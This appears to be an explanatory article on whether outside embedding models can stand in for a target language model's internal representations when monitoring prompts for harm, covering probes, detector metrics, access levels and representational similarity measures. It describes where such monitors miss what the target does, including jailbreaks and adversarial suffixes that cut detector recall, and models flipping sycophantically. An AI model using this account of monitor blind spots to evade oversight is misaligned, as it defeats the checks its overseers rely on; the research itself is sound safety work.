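# When outside embedding models can stand in for a target model's internal concepts

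## Embeddings, activations and probes

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Search engines use these vectors to match questions with documents. In AI safety, someone who cannot look inside a language model can still run an embedding model on its inputs and outputs and use the vectors to judge whether the text is harmful.

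A company that builds a product on a language model rented from a developer may see only its users' prompts and the model's replies. It can still screen prompts with its own embedding model. The company keeps a database of vectors for prompts it knows to be unsafe, computes a vector for each new prompt, and blocks the prompt if its vector is close enough to one in the database. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement and points to ready-made systems that already worked this way. The paper also shows why the method is delicate. "What's the best way to gut a human?" differs by one word from the same question about a fish, and the filter works only if the embedding model puts the two questions far apart.

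The rented model is the target model, whose internal concepts somebody wants to know. The company's embedding model is an outside encoder, because someone other than the target's developer built it. An outside encoder is one kind of surrogate model, meaning any accessible model used in place of the target. The embedding model's score describes a text, but whether it also describes anything inside the target depends on what the two kinds of model compute.

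### From text to activations

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector already there:

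new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which a model's components pass information across layers and positions. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become each token's probability of coming next.

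An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for every input token. Researchers usually keep only a small part of these. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole text. The choice of layer varies more. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) uses the layer six-tenths of the way up, a rule that can be applied to all six of its models, which have between 32 and 48 layers.

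A model's representation of a set of texts is the arrangement of their vectors, meaning which texts lie near each other and along which directions they differ. Vectors can differ in length from model to model, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that even models with vectors of equal length can use different axes. The 17th number in one model's vectors does not correspond to the 17th in another's, so any measure of similarity between models has to compare arrangements.

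### How an embedding model learns its vectors

Many current embedding models begin as ordinary language models. To build Google's Gemini Embedding 2, for example, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*) started from the weights of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, and let every token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. They then averaged the token vectors and multiplied the average by a matrix to get a single vector of 3,072 numbers for the whole input.

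Contrastive training makes that vector useful. The training data are pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each question the network computes its similarity to the right passage and to the other passages in the same batch, which serve as wrong answers. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is in its basic form

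loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity to the right passage, the sum runs over all the candidates, right one included, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two candidates, the right one at similarity 0.8 and a wrong one at 0.6. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the wrong passage also stood at 0.8, the fraction would be one half and the loss 0.69. Training therefore pulls partners together and pushes strangers apart.

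Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, follow what they describe as the standard two-stage recipe. The first stage uses a very large number of loosely matched pairs in batches of 4,096. The second uses cleaner pairs in batches of 512 and adds "hard negatives", which are passages that resemble the right answer but are wrong. The English pairs come from search queries, questions and answers, Quora questions, and sentences that do or do not follow from each other.

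None of these pairs is labeled for harm. Such an encoder separates harmful from harmless text only as far as the difference helped it tell paired texts from unpaired ones, or as far as the language model it started from already drew the distinction. The starting model matters a lot. In Okada and colleagues' English tests with one-billion-parameter models, an embedding model adapted from a language model trained on about 10 trillion tokens averaged 57.6 points on a standard benchmark. An encoder they trained from scratch on about 20 billion tokens averaged 54.8. So an outside encoder often has a similar architecture and similar training text to the models it might stand in for, which gives some reason to expect common structure.

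Even a direct descendant is a different model, though. Contrastive training changed the weights that Gemini Embedding 2 took over from Gemini, and its vectors are not Gemini's activations. (Google built both, so for someone studying Gemini it would not count as an outside encoder anyway.)

### A direction for harm

A vector becomes a harm score by way of a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from vectors. The simplest one needs only averages. Imagine an encoder that gives each text just two numbers, and take three harmful and three harmless prompts with invented values:

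| Prompt | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How to break into a neighbour's house | (4, 1) | 3 |
| How to poison a dog | (5, 2) | 5 |
| How to forge a prescription | (6, 3) | 7 |
| How to bake bread | (1, 2) | −7 |
| How to train a dog | (2, 3) | −5 |
| How to renew a prescription | (3, 4) | −3 |

The harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (2, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, −1), the concept direction for harm in this space, which points from the harmless average to the harmful one. The probe scores a prompt by subtracting the midpoint between the two averages, (3.5, 2.5), from the prompt's vector, multiplying each number in the result by the matching number in the direction, and adding the products. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. A new prompt, "How to get into my own car without the key", has the vector (5,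 3), so its score is 3 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 4, and the probe wrongly classifies it as harmful.

This is a difference-of-means probe. In a real model, the vectors have thousands of numbers and there are hundreds of examples, but the arithmetic is the same. It is also the same for a target's activations and an outside encoder's embeddings, so an overseer without access to the target can carry out every step with embeddings and get a score that looks just like one computed from the target's activations.

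Other probes also use the spread within each group. In the table the two numbers rise and fall together, so that the first minus the second is 3 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. A classifier that learns from the examples, such as logistic regression, can exploit this and settle near the direction (1, −1). On that direction the car prompt gets 2, below all the harmful prompts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the learned direction a filter, from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which the activations actually move when the concept changes. Alpman and Altun write both as a single family:

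w(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γcI]⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages, Σ is the covariance within the groups, c is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. At γ = 1 the covariance no longer affects the direction, which is then the difference of means. As γ falls towards 0 in the toy example, the direction changes from (3, −1) to (1, −1).

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how the model uses the information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that a direction can predict a concept using variation that is only correlated with it, without being the direction along which the model is easiest to change. The direction also depends on the labels used to build it. For a concept such as validity, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts examples by the model's predicted labels rather than the correct ones, because it studies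 what the model classifies as valid. Sorting by the correct labels gives a direction for the property itself, to the extent that the activations encode it.

### Measuring a detector

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. With the car prompt added, the toy example has three harmful and four harmless prompts, which make twelve pairs. The difference-of-means probe orders eleven of them correctly, but it scores the harmless car prompt 4 and the harmful break-in prompt 3. Its AUROC is therefore 11/12, or 0.92.

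A working filter needs a threshold, but AUROC does not depend on which one is chosen. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of harmful cases a filter catches when its threshold is set to flag no more than a chosen share of harmless cases. If the toy filter may raise no false alarms, its threshold must be 4 or higher, and it catches two of the three harmful prompts. If it may flag one in four harmless prompts, it catches all three.

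AUROC can stay high while recall at a low false-alarm rate drops sharply. Alpman and Altun let an attacker use up to 20 queries to search for a suffix that would evade one of their detectors. AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the detector then caught only half of the attacks. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would raise 10,000 false alarms even at 1%, so recall at low false-alarm rates is what matters in practice. The threshold also needs to be set on harmless prompts like those the filter will receive. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold they had set on harmless prompts from one dataset raised too many false alarms on XSTest, which includes safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words. Recall figures are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, and papers use different rates. Bakker and Louizos, for example, report recall at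 10%.

### Levels of access

What an outside party can build depends on what it can get from the target.

| Access | What the party gets | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box access) | Replies to the prompts it sends | Score the text with an outside encoder or another surrogate |
| Text plus token probabilities or input embeddings | Also the odds of candidate next tokens, or the starting vectors of the input tokens | Also measure how close the target came to a different wording |
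| Activations on chosen texts | Vectors from inside the target for texts the party selects | Train a probe on the target itself, or compare its vectors with a surrogate's |
| Full weights | The whole model | Also change activations and observe the effect |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for this range, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps them. Both papers put token probabilities and activations under grey-box. That grouping is too coarse here, because a party can look for the target's concept direction with activations but not with token probabilities alone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box differently, to mean access to logs and system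 prompts but not to the model's internals.

For closed models, the second level of access, token probabilities, has been shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tracked it up to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities, which gives developers a reason to withhold them. Some outsiders, such as the US and British government testing institutes, have deeper access, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide who gets it, and third parties often get only text.

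Developers can read their own models' activations, and Bakker and Louizos report that activation probes already guard against misuse in models the public can use. Outsiders need a stand-in for closed models, whose activations they can't read. Checking a stand-in against the target still requires the target's activations, so Alpman and Altun, like Bakker and Louizos, ran their experiments on open-weight models.

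### The question

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to predict whether a request is harmful and the other to predict whether the model's reply will be unsafe. For a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the harmfulness probe gave 0.998 and the unsafe-reply probe gave 0.069, and the model refused. Any good encoder might detect that the request is harmful, because that is a property of the text, but the refusal depends on this particular model, and another might have complied.

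An outside encoder computes its vector from the text alone, so it gives a prompt the same score whichever model receives it, unless someone fits its probe to a particular target's behaviour. The question is for which concepts and texts that score still shows how the target itself represents harm or intent, and how much access to the target is needed to check. An encoder and a target can agree on a thousand prompts just because both track what the prompts say, so agreement alone is not enough. Cases where two models respond differently to the same prompt are more informative.

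## What it means for an outside encoder to stand in

Suppose an overseer uses an outside encoder to score how harmful requests are, and a target model receives the same requests. Saying that the encoder "stands in" for the target could mean any of five things, which the table orders by how much an overseer could do with each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Label claim | A probe on the encoder's vectors predicts the same text labels as a probe on the target's activations | Labeled texts and the target's activations on them |
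| Geometry claim | Texts that lie close together for the encoder also lie close together for the target | The target's activations on a shared set of texts |
| Map claim | A function turns the encoder's vector for a new text into a good approximation of the target's activation | The target's activations on one set of texts to fit the function and another to test it |
| Tracking claim | The encoder's reading follows the target's even where the target departs from the correct or usual reading | Texts on which the target departs, with its activations or behaviour |
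| Control claim | Changing the target's activations along the matching direction changes what the target does | The target's full weights |

An overseer needs the tracking claim most. A jailbreak (a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training) may lead the target to process a harmful request as harmless, and the overseer wants the encoder's score to reveal that. The label, geometry and map claims are easier to establish, but all three can hold while the tracking claim fails.

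### Labels about the text and labels about the target

An input-property label, such as whether a request is unsafe, depends only on the text, while a model-behaviour label depends on what the target model does with the text. In Alpman and Altun's sycophancy example, a prompt is labelled 1 if the model abandons its own answer for the one the user favours, so the same prompt can be labelled 1 for one model and 0 for another.

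Bakker and Louizos make this distinction within a single dataset. For each multiple-choice question, one probe predicts the correct option and another predicts the option the model will pick. These labels differ only when the model answers incorrectly, so only those questions can show which label a probe has learned. Their safety task falls in between because the label depends partly on text the target model writes. For every target, the same separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labels the prompt and the target's reply together as safe or unsafe.

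Behaviour labels can differ a lot between models. Alpman and Altun looked at prompts where the user's view went against the answer that both models in a pair would otherwise give. On average, the pairs agreed on whether they would flip for only 69.8% of these prompts, and much of that was agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.26:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

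The expected agreement is the level two models would reach if each flipped at its usual rate but on unrelated prompts. Kappa is 0 at that level and 1 for perfect agreement. On these prompts, a difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.91 for its own model's flips. When Alpman and Altun compared the same scores with another model's flips, the AUROC was 0.80. Only the labels differed between the two tests.

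### High accuracy without tracking

Imagine that a target and an encoder each match the true label on 95% of requests, and that their errors are independent. For 2,000 requests, the expected counts are these:

| | Encoder correct | Encoder wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target correct | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
| Target wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The encoder and the target agree on 1,810 requests, or 90.5%, and the label claim holds very well. But the target misreads 100 requests, and the encoder makes the same error on only 5 of them. On the other 95, the encoder gives the correct label, so it is wrong about how the target read each request.

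*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses error consistency, a measure of whether two models agree more than their accuracies alone would predict. It takes the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and corrects for chance in the same way as kappa. Two independent models with 95% accuracy would be right together or wrong together in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. If the observed agreement is also 90.5%, the error consistency is 0, because all the agreement comes from both models following the true labels.

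Overall agreement barely registers the quantity an overseer cares about. Let q be the share of the target's errors that the encoder also makes. With both at 95% accuracy,

agreement = 1 − 2 × 0.05 × (1 − q)

Agreement is 90.5% when q is 0.05 and 95% when q is 0.5. At 99% accuracy, agreement ranges only from 98% with no shared errors to 100% with complete overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, warns that high agreement on a test set may reflect easy inputs, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences.

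Independence is the weakest assumption here, and for language models it is false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. In a second dataset, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies and architectures.

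So a real surrogate probably shares more of the target's errors than it would if their errors were independent. It is hard to tell from these figures how many more, because they cover only questions both models got wrong and come from language models answering questions rather than from probes on embeddings. Even a surrogate that shared 60% of the target's errors would misrepresent the target on the other 40%.

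### Similar geometry and a good map

The same 2,000 requests can satisfy the geometry and map claims too. Suppose each model represents a request as a vector of two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic, and is the same in both models. The second is 1 or −1, depending on the model's own verdict on harm. Each number splits the requests in half. Requests on different topics are then at least 20 apart in either space, and requests on the same topic are at most 2 apart, so the two arrangements look almost identical.

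The simplest map leaves the encoder's vector unchanged. The encoder's and target's verdicts differ on 190 requests, which gives an average squared error of 0.38. The total variance is 101, so this map explains 99.6% of the variance in the target's vectors. But where the target is wrong, the encoder's verdict matches the target's only 5% of the time.

Real activations have a similar imbalance. Alpman and Altun ranked directions by how much ordinary sentences varied along them, and found 97.3% of the variance in the top quarter. Nearly 40% of the weight of their probe for hard maths problems lay outside that quarter. A map can therefore fit activations very well on average and still distort the direction a probe uses. Ridge regression, a flexible linear map, captured 66% of the variance on held-out sentences, while a map that could only rotate and rescale captured 41%. But probes transferred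 to another model with ridge regression did slightly worse than those transferred with the more restricted map, with a typical AUROC of 0.87 against 0.89.

Image classifiers can have similar geometry but behave differently. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied networks trained to resist small malicious changes to an image. On the large ImageNet1k dataset, more robust networks had more similar representations just before the final layer, but their predictions agreed less. Measures that compare whole representations found even greater similarity on images the networks classified differently than on those they classified alike. Only a measure based on nearest neighbours found slightly lower similarity on the images they classified differently. The paper traces the disagreement to the final layer, which turns a representation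 into a class, because the boundaries between classes differed across networks even though the images were arranged in much the same way.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show with algebra why this can happen. Their simplest network turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices. Changing W₂ alone gives a network with identical representations and different outputs. The reverse is also possible. For any invertible matrix Q,

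(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so the hidden vectors can change while every output stays the same. To make the point, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task.

Much of this freedom disappears if a network has to keep working when noise disturbs its weights. Braun and colleagues prove that such networks must use representations whose similarities reflect the task. If trained language models are robust in this way, similar geometry is some evidence of similar function. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) offers similar evidence. When pairs of models brainstormed together, those with more similar representations produced less beyond what one of the models had already produced alone. However, this is a trend across pairs of models, and an overseer needs to know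 about particular texts.

### Public and private information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer a compact way to write what an outside encoder may miss. They treat a model's activation h as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part holds features of the input that any model could extract, such as a question's subject area and the kinds of entities it mentions. The private part holds states specific to one model, such as whether it retrieved the fact it needed. Ashuach and colleagues study whether a model will answer correctly, and they count a state as private knowledge only if it helps predict this. The split also works for harm, since what a request asks for is public, but whether the target took it for a scene in a novel may be private.

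The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, not something anybody can compute directly. A state is "private" if a reader who has the text but not the model can't work it out, even though the text determines the model's activations once the weights are fixed.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this dependence on the reader exact. They fix a family V of permitted readers, for example all linear probes, and measure how much a representation reduces the best loss that any reader in the family can reach. For a representation Z that supplements another representation W in predicting Y, the usable information is

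I_V(Z → Y | W) = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, Z)

where H_V is that lowest loss. Take W as the encoder's vector, Z as the target's activation and Y as whether the target complies. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.40 with the encoder's vector alone and 0.30 with both, the activation adds 0.10. An overseer with only the encoder goes without that 0.10.

One of their theorems shows that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, a reader with unlimited computing power can recover any function of the input equally well from both. A rich embedding might preserve nearly the whole text, and what the target does (leaving aside random sampling) is a function of the text, so such a reader might be able to predict the target from the embedding. But to predict every departure of the target, the reader would in effect have to reconstruct the text and run a copy of the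 target on it, which is far beyond what a linear probe for harm can do.

Reading the target's own activations doesn't guarantee private information either. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models write free answers, ten simple features of the visible text match or beat probes on hidden states. To remove such cues, the researchers built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the right ones for other questions, so a position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. On short paths, a probe on the hidden states scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a score from the model's output and 0.5 for guessing. The probe found information that the output did not show, but that information need not be private in Ashuach and colleagues' sense, because another model could also work out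 where the ant ends up.

A surrogate's private states can also be misleadingly useful, because if the surrogate can't recall an obscure fact, the target probably can't either. In Ashuach and colleagues' data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. The researchers therefore also scored their probes on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave a small advantage for facts and none for maths.

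### The constancy argument

There is also a general reason why one encoder can't track every target:

1. With a fixed probe, an outside encoder's score depends only on the text.
2. Two targets can represent the same text differently.
3. So where two targets differ, a score that nobody has adjusted to either of them cannot be right about both.

The argument also gives a minimum error. Suppose two targets differ in some yes-or-no respect on a share d of texts. On each of those texts, a single reading is wrong about one of them, so the two error rates add up to at least d, and the larger is at least d/2. The average pair of models differed on 30.2% of the sycophancy prompts, so any single set of predictions from the prompts, however good the encoder, would have an error rate of at least 15% for one of the two.

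The argument assumes that the encoder receives the same text for both targets. If the overseer also embeds each target's reply, the texts differ and the scores can too. The scores then provide evidence about the target, but only from what it wrote in its reply.

One reply is that targets differ too little in practice for this to matter. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found give it some support, especially since the correlation rises with accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small sample. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 hard science questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those 15, about twice the rate expected by chance.

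How well one encoder's reading can stand in for many target models depends on the label. Capable models probably differ little over whether a plainly worded request is dangerous, so one reading may serve for many of them. They differ much more over whether to give in to a user. Someone can also make a target different on purpose, for instance by training an open model to comply with requests it used to refuse, and the encoder's score for those requests would stay the same.

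A stronger reply is to adjust the readout. With only black-box access, an overseer can send the target many prompts, record what it does and train a probe on the encoder's vectors to predict that behaviour. Each target then gets its own probe, and the score depends on the target because the target's behaviour supplies the labels. Klabunde and colleagues' results are encouraging. When they retrained the final layers of their image classifiers, the networks' predictions became more alike, so a new readout can remove some differences without changing the underlying representation.

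This answers the constancy argument, because the reading is no longer the same for every target, but it doesn't establish the tracking claim. The overseer still has to test the probe on texts where the target departs from the usual reading, which may be scarce. If the target departs on 5% of prompts, 2,000 recorded prompts contain only 100 examples to learn from and to test on. If the encoder gives two requests almost the same vector but the target treats them differently, no practical probe on those vectors will separate them. The probe also needs refitting when the developer updates the target.

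Even a probe that passes the test predicts only the target's behaviour, which doesn't determine its internal state. A target might comply with a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway, and both cases produce the same label. Braun and colleagues' algebra allows an extreme case in which two networks give identical outputs for every input but have quite different hidden vectors. Black-box testing could not tell them apart.

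### Reading a state and changing it

The control claim is causal. A model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations, so researchers test the claim by changing the activations and observing what the model does.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, about real and invented places, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. They then added the difference-of-means direction to the activations while the model was answering. If the model relied on that direction to decide when to decline, this should have produced more refusals, but the model declined less often and made up more answers. The direction that did produce refusals was nearly at right angles to the ones that detected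 invented places, and detected them only weakly. So a direction can also pass the control test without being good at detecting the concept.

Another unwanted behaviour is that Gemma wraps JSON, a common data format, in formatting marks. Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that both predicted whether the marks would appear and, when added, removed them every time. They also found that the angle between the directions for detection and control does not predict whether control will work, so it has to be tested for each concept.

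Other experiments found similar gaps. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe on a Gemma model could read whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the risks the model took. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe down into smaller features. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by their activity. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for changing it in all three models.

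The control claim is even harder to establish for an outside encoder. The concept direction lies in the encoder's space, so someone has to map it into the target's space and then edit the target's activations while the target runs, and an overseer with black-box access can do neither.

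## How similarity between two models is measured

Testing the geometry claim is simpler than testing control because it doesn't require changing anything inside the target. A researcher runs the same set of texts, called anchors, through both models and records the resulting vectors in two tables, X for the encoder and Y for the target. Each row is one text's vector, with one coordinate per column.

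### Why the columns do not match

The two tables often differ in width, and even at equal widths their columns do not correspond. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that swapping all the connections of two hidden neurons swaps two columns without changing the function the network computes. Training starts from random weights, so the order of the columns is arbitrary.

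Rotations cause the same problem. In the toy encoder used earlier to build a harm probe, the harmful prompts averaged (5, 2), the harmless ones averaged (2, 3), and the harm direction was (3, −1). A quarter turn of that space moves each point (a, b) to (−b, a) and keeps all the distances between prompts the same. The averages become (−2, 5) and (−3, 2), and the old direction gives both a score of −11. A probe copied over unchanged can therefore no longer tell the groups apart, although the direction (1, 3) now separates them as well as (3, −1) did before.

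A useful measure must therefore give the same score after certain transformations of either table. Rotations and reflections keep all distances and angles. Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor, and a shift adds the same vector to every row. Invertible linear transformations are a wider class that includes rotations but can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as no direction shrinks to zero.

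Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore all invertible linear transformations. Some argue that it should, because a network's next layer can undo them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that the scale of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent learns from those directions first. Both arguments apply to harm probes. Stretching a space does not change what a linear probe could read with unlimited examples, but a probe with a few hundred examples may fail to find a direction that has been shrunk almost to nothing.

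### Comparing distances

The following five texts will serve for all the measures. To keep the arithmetic short, each invented model gives a text only one number.

| Text | Encoder | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A: What helps a baby sleep through the night? | 0 | 0 |
| B: What helps a toddler sleep through a storm? | 1 | 1 |
| C: What helps a neighbour sleep through a burglary? | 3 | 7 |
| D: How do I break into a flat unnoticed? | 8 | 8 |
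| E: How do I break into a car unnoticed? | 10 | 10 |

Text C is a harmful request worded like a harmless one. The encoder groups it with the questions about sleep, while the target groups it with the texts about break-ins. Both models group the other texts the same way.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It avoids the columns by comparing distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compute it as

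RSA = rank correlation of δ(xᵢ, xⱼ) with δ(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs of texts i < j

where δ is a distance, and rank correlation means sorting each model's distances and correlating their places in the order. Five texts make ten pairs. Six of the ten distances are the same in both models, and the four that involve C differ: C is 5 away from D for the encoder, for example, and 1 away for the target. The RSA score is 0.81.

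With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling a model's vectors doesn't change the RSA score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that this depends on the choice of distance function δ. With correlation distance, even a rotation can change the score, because correlation distance first subtracts each vector's average coordinate from that vector, and the average depends on the axes. RSA measures global structure. A thousand texts make 499,500 pairs, most of which match unrelated texts, so the score mostly reflects whether the same texts are far apart in both models.

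### Comparing neighbours

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest texts. For each text, list its k nearest neighbours in each model, count how many appear on both lists, and average:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

Here n is the number of texts, and Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the two lists for text i. With k = 2, the five texts give:

| Text | Encoder's neighbours | Target's neighbours | Shared |
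|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C | 2 of 2 |
| B | A, C | A, C | 2 of 2 |
| C | B, A | D, E | 0 of 2 |
| D | E, C | C, E | 2 of 2 |
| E | D, C | D, C | 2 of 2 |

The average overlap is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. An overseer who saw only this average might be satisfied, but the zero comes from the only text whose wording hides the harm.

The score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average. Gröger and colleagues prove that this chance level is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 in their own experiments, with 1,024 inputs and k = 10. Both the score and the chance level depend on k. With k = 1, the chance level falls to 0.25 and the five texts score 0.6, because D's nearest neighbour also changes, from E to C.

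The measure is local, and changes that leave the neighbour lists intact don't affect it. These include rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform scaling and many nonlinear distortions. For example, if the encoder had put D at 800 and E at 1,000, no list would change. So two models can share all their neighbours and still differ widely in how far apart they place the clusters.

### Rotating one model onto the other

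Procrustes distance measures what is left over after the best possible rotation. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, first centre each table so that every column averages zero. They then pad the narrower table with columns of zeros and scale both so that their squared entries add up to 1. After that the distance is

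d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖*)

where Q is a rotation or reflection, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Identical arrangements have a distance of 0, and arrangements with nothing in common have a distance of √2, about 1.41. After centring and scaling, the measure ignores shifts, uniform scaling, rotations and reflections. It is global, because a single Q has to suit all the texts at once. (The same Q can also carry a probe from one model to the other.)

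The Procrustes distance between the two models on the five texts is 0.41. Unlike the other scores, it divides naturally into a contribution from each text. After alignment, C is 0.36 away from its counterpart and the other four texts are each about 0.09 away, so C accounts for 80% of the squared distance.

Computing these leftovers requires the target's activations on the texts in question, but results from Hosseini and colleagues suggest that other models might help estimate them. They aligned four large vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and measured how far each model's representation of an image lay from the consensus. Disagreement among any three models predicted the fourth's distance from the consensus, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. An overseer with several surrogates might therefore treat disagreement among them as a warning about the target, though a weak one, since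 even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Nobody has shown that this relationship holds for text about harm.

Procrustes distance also obeys the rules of an ordinary distance, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) explains. So if, on the same anchors, an encoder lies 0.2 from an open model and the open model lies 0.3 from the target, the encoder is at most 0.5 from the target. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the distance between suitably normalised tables limits how much linear readouts of the two models, such as probes, can differ on average. The average is over many possible readouts, so the readouts for a single concept, such as harm, could differ by more.

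### Matching directions

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, allows much more than a rotation. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the texts:

ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has as many pairs as the narrower table has columns. The score is usually the mean of the correlations between the two sums in each pair. For the five texts, each table has only one column, so the score is the correlation between those two columns, 0.92.

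CCA is a global measure that is unaffected by shifts and invertible linear transformations. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) shows that CCA and Procrustes distance belong to the same family of measures. To get from Procrustes to CCA, a researcher whitens each table (stretches it until the variance is the same in every direction) before rotating.

That freedom is a problem when there are few anchors. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are texts, a measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to any two representations of full rank. With 1,000 anchors and vectors of 4,096 numbers, mean CCA would normally be 1, even if someone shuffled the rows of one table. The usual fix, SVCCA, runs CCA only on the highest-variance directions, often keeping enough of them to cover 99% of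 the variance. It therefore leaves out the concept of harm if that lies in the remaining 1%.

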